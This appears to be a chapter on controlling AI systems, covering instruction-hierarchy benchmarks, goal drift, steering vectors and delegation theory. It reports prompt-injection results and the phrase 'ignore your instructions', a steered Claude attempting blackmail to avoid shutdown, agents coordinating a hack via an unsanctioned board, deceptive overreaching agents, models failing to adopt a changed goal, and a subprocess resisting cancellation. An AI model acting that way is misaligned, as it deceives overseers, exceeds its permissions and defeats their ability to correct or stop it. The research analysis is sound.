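Early in 2025, ranking system messages above user messages had little effect on many models. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. It combined each task with six kinds of conflicting constraints, such as "English only" and "French only". It put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them, for a total of 1,200 cases. The models satisfied a single constraint 75% to 91% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, each model's average rate of obeying the system message was between 9.6% and 45.8%.

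Stating the ranking in words worked much better. Llama 3.1 70B's obedience rose from 14.2% to 75.8% when the prompt labelled the two constraints and specified which took priority, and to 79.7% when this guidance appeared in the user's message. The model could evidently follow a stated ranking, but putting a constraint in the system message did little by itself to give it priority.

More recent models do better on average, but they differ widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user challenged the system message, and in others, text from a tool interfered with the user's task. The table shows how often some of the models upheld the higher-ranking requirement.

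| Model | System against user | User against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's scores show that a model can keep to its instructions when a user contradicts them but follow a web page that does the same. When tool text conflicted with their instructions, the models kept to restrictions on disclosing information 80.3% of the time, but to the required format or language only 49.8% of the time, perhaps because developers have concentrated on the more harmful failures. Claude's 100% is impressive, but the benchmark builds its conflicting instructions from templates and does not adapt them to a model's replies, whereas Guo and colleagues' paid testers could adapt theirs.

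A detailed warning in the system message about instructions in tool text also helps some models. It raised mean compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok improved from 31% to 88.9%, while Qwen stayed at about 5%. The warning is an instruction in the prompt, so it can only protect a model that already gives the system message some weight.

These tests don't show why a system message overrides other instructions when it does. It comes first, has a special role and usually reads like a policy, and any of these might matter. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied the three separately in 14 downloadable models with up to 122 billion parameters. They set up conflicts over things like how to style a name or where to save a file, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies.

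The position of two conflicting lines strongly affected which one the models followed. When both lines were in the same message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, models followed the first one only 23% to 63% of the time. By contrast, Guo and colleagues instructed their checking model that the later of two equally ranked instructions should take precedence.

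The system role had less effect than its place in the hierarchy would suggest. In most conflicts between a policy at the start of the system message and later text, the Qwen models followed the later text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose training included the hierarchy, mostly followed the policy when they acted at all. But in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when it came in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user's message. Models might follow the hierarchy more closely when more is at stake than the style of a name. At most 2.9% of the replies to a conflict between two sources flagged or hedged it, so a person whose instruction was not followed would seldom find out from the reply.

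*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) likewise finds no common pattern across eight models. Some favour the system message, some favour the user, and in others the channel makes no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system message has more influence in larger models.

### Goal drift

As an agent works, its prompt grows to include its earlier actions and their results. This record can lead the agent away from its original goal even if nobody writes a conflicting instruction. Researchers call this goal drift.

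In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift using a simulation in which an agent manages a fund. The agent's system message instructed it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to change. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal without this pressure, and 60% with it, had a drift score of 0.2.

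All four models drifted from their assigned goals. When the system message simply stated that the goal was profit, final drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. They fell significantly when the message added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely.

In a harder version, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its goal almost perfectly even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents drifted more by failing to sell their old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

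Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. The system message might lose influence as it gets further back in the context, the agent might continue the pattern of its own past behaviour, or some models might be worse than others at reminding themselves of the goal. To test distance, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance alone could not explain it. They then restored the original messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that an agent's past actions work like the examples in a prompt. They regard this evidence as only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that goes on producing random strings would also get a high drift score without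 pursuing any other goal. Finally, they had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue each other's profit-seeking phases, to see whether Claude's reasoning about the goal helped to keep an agent to it. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude's phase than after its own, and Claude drifted more after GPT-4o mini's, but most of these differences were not statistically significant either.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 steps under the original pressure. However, several of these models drifted when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the goal in the system message. Most models recovered well in a simulation of an emergency room, so the problem may depend on the task.

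In another experiment, Menon and colleagues tested whether people can change an agent's goal. After 15 steps, they rewrote the system message to change the goal from profit to lower emissions, but kept the record of the agent's actions, which still favoured the old goal. Emails and news articles argued against the current goal throughout. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually succeeded. The models that failed resemble patients who keep sorting cards by the old rule.

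Obeying the system message and resisting drift also seem to be different abilities. When the user directly contradicted the system message, Qwen3-235B followed the system message more often than any model except the two newer GPT models, yet it drifted easily. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user in such conflicts but switched goals reliably when the system message changed. A high score on a test of the hierarchy therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its goal over a long task.

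A prompt gives the model a target, but nothing outside the model compares the agent's progress with that target. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds this feedback by training an external agent to supervise the work and steer the system back when it drifts, without changing the models that do the work.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Training, warnings and supervision all leave the goal and the material on the same channel. A more radical remedy is to separate them. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) describes a language model as a function with two arguments, one for instructions and one for data. Its separation score measures how differently the model responds to the same short instruction depending on which argument contains it. A model that joins the two arguments scores 0 because it receives the same text either way. A model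 that never treats data as instructions is at the other extreme, and real models should fall in between.

*ASIDE* (2025) builds the separation between instructions and data into the network. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Normally a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, but in ASIDE the embedding also depends on whether the token belongs to the instructions or the data. The software that assembles the prompt marks which is which, so the text of a document cannot change how it is marked. The network still has to learn to treat the two kinds of embedding differently. The experiments use six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and leave out training against attacks, so that any benefit must come from the architecture.

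Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not always give the right result. If a user writes "do what this email asks", a model that never follows instructions in data will fail to help. The shop's returns policy is a harder case because it arrives as data, but the shop wants it to determine who gets a refund. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore change the model's mapping without writing an instruction. Separate channels could prevent a document from passing as the shop's instructions, but the shop would still have to decide whose documents the model should rely on.

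## Language models: goals imposed on internal activations

Even with separate channels, an instruction reaches a language model as text. Someone who runs the model can instead change its activations directly, as researchers did with the maze-solving network. To do this for a task such as translation, the person must first find out how the model represents the task.

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state. It begins as the token's embedding, and every layer adds to it. Components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and the rest of the layer processes what is already there. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the latest token's hidden state. If a prompt reads "hot → cold, wet → dry, old →", the final hidden state of the last arrow must lead the model to predict "young". In earlier layers, the same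 state might hold information about the task, which is to give the opposite.

### Extracting a task from examples

Two groups found such information in 2023. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted it in six steps:

1. They gave a model many prompts with worked examples of a task, kept those it completed correctly, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.
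2. They gave it prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They selected the heads that raised this probability most across many tasks. In GPT-J, an early open model with 448 heads, they selected ten.
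5. They added up the selected heads' average outputs for one task. This sum is the task's function vector.
6. They gave the model a new word without any examples and added the function vector to the hidden state of the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

On six tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals and French translations, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the larger Llama 2 70B from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how well the vector replaces the examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally completed "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the vector for French it wrote "tous les jours".

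In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) showed a model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and recorded the last arrow's hidden state at a middle layer. They then gave the model only the real query, "Corn →", and replaced the arrow's state at that layer with the recorded one. The recorded state came from the prompt about plums, so it could not contain the answer for corn. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, while without the examples or the recorded state they reached only 10–20%.

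Hendel and colleagues also tested the model on prompts whose examples conflicted with the inserted vector. In one test, the prompt's examples turned verbs into the past tense, while the vector came from examples that turned "go" into "going". The model followed the vector 95% of the time in that test, and 77% and 78% of the time in two other pairs of conflicting tasks.

All these tasks were simple, and Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token answers. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the vectors a model forms by itself are often weak and mixed with information about the query, and proposes a way to train models to form cleaner ones. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends Todd and colleagues' method from worked examples to written instructions, and *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*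 (2025) extends it to relations between objects in pictures.

### Does the vector change the mapping?

Hendel and colleagues describe the model as a function f(x; θ), where x is the query and θ is the task vector. This is the formula for mapping control, with θ as the goal. Because the network is nonlinear, adding a vector can make some units more responsive to the query without changing any weights. The task units in the Stroop network have the same effect.

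However, a vector could also produce the right answers by output control. If it made all capital cities more likely, the word "Netherlands" might be enough for the model to answer "Amsterdam". Todd and colleagues checked this by converting each function vector into words. The vector for capitals gave words such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. They then built new vectors that matched the originals only on their 100 most likely words. For capitals, the new vector reached 58% accuracy, compared with 83% for the original, so favouring a category of answers may explain much of the effect. For antonyms, the new vector reached only 5%, compared with 48%. The original vectors also had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation that needs the layers in between.

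Some parts of a function vector resemble input control. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item, copy the last item or give the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the vectors for these tasks:

capital of last = capital of first + copy last − copy first

The difference between the two copying vectors changes which item the model processes, and the vector for capitals supplies the rule. With the combined vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6% with the combined vector and 45% with examples.

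*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, inserting the vector may be more like adding one condensed example to the input than choosing a rule.

### Steering with a difference

Researchers can also make vectors for styles, topics and character traits. They collect the hidden states from texts that have the desired property and from texts that lack it, then subtract one average from the other:

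v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

They usually scale v to a length of 1. While the model writes, software replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the steering. The direction v is called a steering vector.

Suppose the shop from the kettle example wants its model to reply in French, and the hidden state has only two numbers. The model writes in French if the first number is above zero, and it grants a refund if the second number is above zero. The average state is (2, 2) for the French examples and (−2, −1) for the English ones. The second numbers differ because more of the French customers happened to be entitled to refunds. The difference between the averages is (4, 3), so v = (0.8, 0.6). A customer with no right to a refund now writes in English, which puts the model in state (−1, −1).

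| α | New state | Language | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −1) | English | refused |
| 1 | (−0.2, −0.4) | English | refused |
| 1.5 | (0.2, −0.1) | French | refused |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.2) | French | granted by mistake |

Steering works here only if α is between 1.25 and about 1.67. For a customer whose message puts the model in state (−2, −1), no value works, because French requires an α above 2.5 and the refund decision goes wrong at a much lower α. Better-matched examples would have given v = (1, 0) and avoided the problem. In a real network, though, the directions for two properties may overlap no matter how carefully someone chooses the examples.

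### How well steering works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their replies to ordinary requests. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scored 2, 2 and 1 got 1.5, and a reply that scored 0 on any of them got 0.

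| Method | What it changes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | activations, by a small trained edit | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | weights, by a small trained addition | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | activations, along v | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations, along a direction found without labelled examples | 0.165 |

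The simple difference in means did poorly, even though Wu and colleagues chose the best α for each concept. With every steering method, a larger α made the model follow requests less well. The score for prompting rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for the difference in means hardly changed. Nobody was trying to make the models disobey, so the comparison does not test whether steering withstands hostile text better than a prompt does.

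The same vectors were much better at detecting concepts. When one passage contained a concept and another did not, the difference-in-means vector gave the passage with the concept a higher score about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a language model asked to judge them. A direction that reliably detects a property therefore may not be a good way to produce it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. With a better way to select and label these directions, the autoencoders came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. That would still be well below prompting, by Wu and colleagues' figures.

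Averages also hide large differences between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which the same vector strongly affected some prompts, left others unchanged and had the opposite of the intended effect on some. Vectors often worked poorly after minor rephrasing. At a moderate strength, they lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points, but high strengths made the writing worse. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) investigates whether one can predict a vector's reliability from how clearly the two sets of examples separate.

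Side effects may be easier to predict. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could change another without the reverse being true. The researchers could largely forecast these effects from the unsteered model. An operator could use these forecasts to decide what to test before applying a vector.

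### Where a model holds what it is working on

Much of this research used small or old models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied commercial models from the AI company Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. For each word w and each layer, they calculated

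v_w = average of ∂s_w/∂h,

where s_w is the score the model gives to w and ∂s_w/∂h is how much that score changes with the hidden state h. Averaging over a thousand prompts picks out a general readiness to say the word, as opposed to its role in one text.

Between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers, these directions carry concepts that the model is using but has not written down. About 25 are active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was among the active directions. A prompt can therefore activate a concept inside the model without any sign of it in the output.

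To test whether the model uses these concepts, they measured how much of each of two directions a hidden state contained and exchanged the amounts. The results include examples of all three kinds of control:

| Situation | Exchange | Change in output | Closest kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives the number of legs of "the animal that spins webs" | "spider" for "ant" | 8 becomes 6 | Input control, since the same question now applies to another animal |
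| The model chooses A or B after a good result from A | "repeat" for "switch" | A becomes B | Mapping control, since the same history now leads to another choice |
| The model writes a line that must rhyme with "night" | "fight" for "light" | "coming fight" becomes "morning light" | Output control by target, since an earlier word changes to suit the new ending |

The kind of control that steering provides therefore depends on how later layers use the direction, not just on the formula. The exchange produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 on 50 questions that, like the one about the spider, required an unstated intermediate step.

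These directions may also help explain why a difference in means steers poorly. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors in a similar way and split each into a part along the word directions and a remainder. The word part made up only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance. They then used each part to try to change which sport, country or other item the model said it was thinking of. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the word part, but in only 5% with the remainder adjusted to equal strength. Most of an ordinary steering vector might therefore do little for the intended change while still disturbing other computations.

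Even a successful exchange changes only some of the model's behaviour. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the word direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues call such continuation automatic because it does not depend on these word directions. They warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the directions too, much as the woman's fridge habit would persist after a change in her critic's values. Their method also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and they do not yet know what determines which concepts become active.

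### Using vectors during training

In 2025 work with Anthropic, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which apply the difference in means to traits such as flattering the user or making up facts. A language model writes opposing system messages, for example one that asks for flattery and one that asks for honest criticism. The vector is the target model's average activation during replies to the first kind of message minus its average during replies to the second. Subtracting the vector from the target model's activations weakens the trait, but strong steering also harms general ability.

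Chen and colleagues found that adding the vector of an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can prevent the model from acquiring that trait. Suppose the training data contain flattering replies, and imitating them requires a flattery value of 3 in the hidden state. Normally, training would change the weights until they produced this value. If the vector already supplies 3, the weights can stay as they are, and the value returns to 0 when the developers remove the vector. In tests on two small open models, this method limited unwanted changes in character and damaged general ability less than subtracting the vector after fine-tuning. It works only for traits the developers have thought to look for.

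Gurnee and colleagues influenced the activations through training rather than by adding a vector. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, partway through its tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. In later tests without the request to reflect, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its work. The directions for words such as "honestly" had become more active before it answered. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22, which is good evidence that the training worked through them.

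### What a steering vector protects and what it costs

The main advantage of a steering vector over a prompt is that outside text cannot overwrite it. A web page containing "ignore your instructions" cannot edit v or α, because the operator's software stores them and applies them at every step. The vector also stays at full strength however long the conversation becomes.

Hostile text can still change the hidden state to which the software adds the vector. If a message moves the state in the shop example from (−1, −1) to (−3, −1), an α of 1.5 no longer produces French. The software could instead use clamping, which raises α until the state's component along v reaches a fixed value. A value of 0.1 gives an α of 1.5 for the original state and 3.1 for the new one. But clamping controls only the component along v. The new state becomes (−0.52, 0.86), so the model still writes in English and now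 grants the refund by mistake.

Steering can also remove a safeguard unintentionally. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never tried to in 180 runs. After they suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which reflected its recognition that the scenario was a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The suppression changed how Claude interpreted the situation without giving it a new goal.

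Vectors are also much coarser than written goals. A single direction can make a model more formal or more cautious, but it probably cannot express "give refunds within 60 days unless the customer broke the kettle". A constant vector also keeps acting after the goal is met. If the shop steered its model towards asking for order numbers, the vector would keep pushing the model to ask even after the customer had supplied one, unless later layers or additional software took the answer into account. The shop would do better to write its detailed policy in the prompt and use vectors to detect departures from it, since vectors have so far been more reliable for detection than for control.

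## Delegation: handing a goal to a subsystem that pursues goals itself

However detailed the shop's policy is, it won't cover everything customers write about. The shop could instead ask an employee to keep customers satisfied at a reasonable cost, and let her decide whom to refund and when to phone the warehouse. This is delegation, which means controlling a subsystem by giving it a criterion or goal to apply on its own.

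A thermostat also applies its target by itself, but it can only turn the heating on or off. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a delivery company's truck driver. The company gives him a route and a schedule, and he sets further goals for driving the truck and handing over the parcels. The company cannot replace his goals as easily as it could turn a dial, so it has to influence them through rules, pay and instructions.

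### What counts as control

Defining control as any dependence of behaviour on a goal is too broad to be of much use, since it covers both the driver and the thermostat. In 2022, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen looked for a better definition and considered four: one element might control another by making it do something, by determining its behaviour or the outcome, by modifying its state, or by selecting something according to a criterion.

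None of these definitions satisfied Benson-Tilsen. The words "make", "determine", "modify" and "select" are about as unclear as "control". We could define them precisely in terms of causes, but he thinks this would leave something out. Saying that a desire for ice cream controls where someone is walking explains her path, and explanations are not always causal. Some of the definitions also seem too broad, because they imply that a message controls a woman who reads it and sensibly revises her beliefs. He finds this counterintuitive, though possibly right.

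He also avoids defining control in terms of values, because a mind might have no fixed values, or might push the world in a direction that nothing inside it represents. Two agents could also have the same decision-making machinery but different goals, and he wants the concept to cover the influence of the machinery as well as that of the goals.

Richard Kennaway replied that to control something is to keep a measurable property of it close to a reference value despite other influences, as control systems such as thermostats do. By this definition, water that freezes in a crack splits the rock without controlling it. Slate workers used to leave wet slabs out in the cold so that ice would split them into thin sheets. The workers, not the ice, controlled the slate, because they did whatever was necessary to get the right result. Similarly, an avalanche determines what happens to a village in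 its path but would not change course if the village were somewhere else.

Benson-Tilsen accepted this as one notion of control but said it did not answer his question of what determines the direction in which a mind pushes the world. Kennaway answered that the reference values determine it, in a large hierarchy of control systems like the one Powers described. Benson-Tilsen still wanted to know where the reference values come from and in what terms the mind states them. Kennaway conceded that nobody knows how such a hierarchy develops.

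Kennaway's definition is better than the other four at excluding mere causes, and it suggests a useful test. If the driver finds another road when his usual one is closed, he is probably trying to reach the address and not just following a habit. But the definition fits delegation poorly. A detour may first take the driver away from the address, which increases the distance his actions are supposed to reduce. We could measure the distance along the best open road instead, but someone would have to find that road, which is part of the driver's job. Goals such as "keep customers satisfied" are even harder to express as a single measurable property.

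### Kinds of delegation

Benson-Tilsen did not settle on a definition, but he did distinguish several relationships between a controller and what it controls:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterial delegation | Setting a criterion that a subsystem applies when it controls other things | Telling a search program which results count as a success |
| Goal delegation | Criterial delegation in which the criterion is an outcome to bring about | Asking a driver to get a parcel to a customer by noon |
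| Superiority | Having control that is broader, reaches further and finds new means more readily | The company can open depots and hire staff, while the driver can only make deliveries |
| Domination | Controlling a subsystem in order to stay superior to it | The company forbids drivers to deal with its customers directly |
| Cybernetic control | Criterial delegation to a subsystem by something mostly superior to it | An officer gives orders to a soldier |

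A criterion can affect how well a subsystem does something without affecting what it aims at. Benson-Tilsen's example is a quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among the options that score above a threshold. Suppose five routes have a 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% chance of getting a parcel to its address on time. With a threshold of 55%, the agent chooses among four routes and succeeds 75% of the time on average. With a threshold of 75%, it chooses between two and succeeds 85% of the time. The address stays the same, so changing the threshold is criterial delegation but not goal delegation. Benson-Tilsen says the same about setting a thermostat, because he thinks only a system that can act in a range of areas has goals.

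The threshold restricts the agent's choices and a delegated goal gives it a target, so both are forms of output control. The delegate may then control its own inputs and internal mapping. For example, a driver with a parcel to deliver decides which signs to look for and which of his skills to use.

In cybernetic control, the controller is superior to the subsystem in most respects but not all, since otherwise it would gain nothing by delegating. A person can do far more than a heater but cannot warm a room as well. The controller usually has to keep giving the subsystem new information and instructions. Asking a favour of a free person is not cybernetic control, because she can refuse. Designing a car is mostly not cybernetic control either, because the car controls nothing, but the designer's choice of axle thickness does set a target for the lathe that makes the axle.

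### Why useful delegates are hard to control

The company benefits from letting the driver choose his own means. Suppose three roads lead to an address, and each is closed on 20% of days, independently of the others. A driver who must take one particular road can get there on 80% of days. If he may take any of them, he can get there on 99.2% of days, and the company doesn't need to know which roads are closed. The driver, as the subsystem, handles the disturbances, just as a thermostat does once its target is set.

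However, one of the roads may cross a weak bridge or pass a school at closing time. The company can forbid a road only if it anticipates the problem, and each ban makes deliveries less reliable. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment. Variety is a system's capacity to deal with whatever its environment does, and alignment is how much pursuing one goal helps to achieve another. Rules that keep a subsystem's goals aligned with higher-level goals usually leave it with fewer ways to respond. Giving up some control at a low level can therefore improve control at a higher one, as when managers let skilled employees decide how to solve a complex problem.

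Breadth also gives a delegate more ways to avoid control. A driver who knows the customers and can rent a truck could start his own business, whereas a heater can only heat. Benson-Tilsen adds that a delegate is harder to control if it is ambitious, and he defines ambition as how far something would push the world if nothing stopped it. Whatever its goal, an ambitious delegate is more likely to benefit from escaping domination. He thinks an agent that stops once a result is good enough is easier to dominate than one that always looks for the best.

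He also distinguishes yearning from pursuing. A delegate that yearns for a goal takes opportunities it already knows how to use, while one that pursues the goal looks for new opportunities and learns whatever it needs. A pursuing delegate will succeed more often when the usual means fail, but its controller will find its actions harder to predict.

Agents given a bounded task can exceed its bounds. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More generally, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. METR knew of no case outside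 artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. There is therefore stronger evidence that agents go too far in pursuing a task than that they try to escape control altogether.

### Sending a subprocess for coffee

Delegation may also happen inside a single mind. Suppose a woman wants caffeine, decides on coffee and starts a mental subprocess to get it. The coffee machine is broken, so she settles for tea. The subprocess should now stop, but if its only goal is to get coffee, tea does not satisfy that goal.

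Suppose coffee is worth 10 to the woman and tea is worth 8. The effort involved subtracts 1 if she uses the machine, 2 if she makes tea and 6 if she walks to a coffee shop. The subprocess subtracts the same amounts for effort and also values coffee at 10, but it gives tea no value.

| Option | Score for the woman | Score for the subprocess |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee from the machine | 9 | 9 |
| Tea | 6 | −2 |
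| Coffee from the shop | 4 | 4 |

While the machine works, the same option is best for both the woman and the subprocess. Once it breaks, the woman's best option is tea and the subprocess's is the shop. Being cancelled would give the subprocess a score of 0, so if it chose its actions by score alone, it would give up as many as 4 points to prevent her from cancelling it. If it valued coffee at 100, it would give up as many as 94. The same high value would also make it try harder to find coffee when the nearest shop was shut.

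For the woman to have her tea in peace, the subprocess has to accept several conditions:

- It works only within a given area, such as the kitchen, unless she extends it.
- It reports what it is doing, so that she finds out that the machine is broken.
- It does not consider certain options, such as making her forget about the tea.
- It stops when she cancels the errand and does not treat this as an obstacle to overcome.
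- It lets her change its goal or its way of working without its consent.
- It loses influence if it works against her goals, and it has no lasting way to resist this.

One AI safety researcher calls a subprocess under such conditions "managed". An unmanaged subprocess can pursue its preferences without limits, resist pressure and decide whether anyone may modify it. There are many degrees between the two. The researcher suggests that this distinction is much of what people mean when they contrast instrumental goals, which serve some further goal, with terminal goals, which people pursue for their own sake. Getting coffee, for example, looks instrumental because the process that seeks caffeine can call it off.

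However, managing a subprocess may require the woman to rule out many useful options in order to exclude a few harmful ones. For example, a subprocess confined to the kitchen cannot borrow a coffee machine from next door. The researcher reports that closely managed subprocesses seem weaker in surprisingly many ways, and suggests that they fail too often for other processes to rely on them. This observation is informal, and nobody has measured the effect.

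The proposed alternative is for the woman to choose a subprocess she can trust, one that itself values honesty and cooperation and would stop because it did not want to interfere with her plans. She would then need no kill switch, but she would have to know what the subprocess valued. She couldn't learn this from its behaviour while the machine works, because a trustworthy subprocess and one that cares only about coffee would both go to the machine.

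There is also little mathematics for describing such a relationship. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group that studies systems made up of people and AI, told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that existing theories mostly describe influence in one direction. Social choice theory, for example, describes how individuals' preferences combine into a group decision. It cannot easily describe a company wanting its employees to be more loyal, which is a preference about their preferences. Market models include influence in both directions, since traders set prices and prices affect traders, but the traders usually interact only by buying and selling. Employees can also advise one another or make private agreements.

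The researcher who proposed the distinction also fears that loosely managed AI systems will outcompete closely managed ones, and that this will pressure developers to loosen their control. This could happen where success depends on speed or on finding new strategies. It is less likely where customers pay for reliability. For example, a delivery company doesn't benefit from a driver's resourcefulness if the driver keeps the parcels.

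### Criteria that are lost on the way down

The coffee subprocess did well by the criterion it had, but the woman cared about caffeine and effort, and she passed down only the goal "coffee". A higher level almost always leaves something out when it delegates, because stating all its criteria would take longer than doing the job.

This makes it hard to judge a subsystem on its own. Suppose a robot must grip object B before it can move object A into storage. Its subroutine for gripping B keeps running suggested plans until B is in the gripper. A planning routine produces a plan to turn on the radio and then grip B. The plan works, but turning on the radio seems unnecessary.

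Whether the planning routine is doing a bad job depends on the rest of the robot. If a higher level counts steps, taking two instead of one is inefficient, even though the routine was never given that criterion. If a higher level has the goal of having the radio on, the routine is doing what the robot needs, though it was never given that goal either. A higher level may even have detected the extra step and kept it for this reason, in which case an engineer who removed it to tidy up the code would make the robot worse at achieving its goals.

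We can find out what a subsystem is for by looking at what calls it and what happens to its output. The robot repeats the suggested plans until B is in the gripper, which is good evidence that the routine exists to get B gripped. Labels such as "goal" help only if they correspond to something in the world. Any standards that higher levels use to check the work of lower ones are also evidence of the robot's overall goal. Several goals may still fit the same structure, since the code for gripping B is the same whether or not the robot needs the radio on.

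In organisations, managers often replace criteria with something easier to measure. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company pays a bonus to drivers who deliver all their parcels in a day. It counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A dishonest driver could scan the parcel and keep it, and a hurried one could leave it on the doorstep, where someone might steal it. In a real case, the bank Wells Fargo was accused of rewarding staff so heavily for opening additional accounts that they set up fake ones.

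The company could add criteria, such as a required signature, but the driver would still meet situations they don't cover. The company could also ask him to report anything unusual, as the coffee subprocess should report that the machine is broken. This works only if he recognises what the company would want to know. If nobody has told him that a parcel contains medicine, he may see no reason to report a day's delay.

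### Putting the parts of an agent in separate systems

A delegate is hard to control partly because it combines a goal with the ability to plan and act. These can be separate. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to carry out its plans. People already obtain some of these from others:

| What the other party supplies | What the person or organisation still supplies | Example |
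|---|---|---|
| Planning | Goals, understanding and action | A coach who suggests what to do, given the client's description |
| Planning and understanding | Goals and action | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment at home |
| Planning, action and local understanding | Goals and a broader understanding of why the task matters | An employee who builds a website to a brief |
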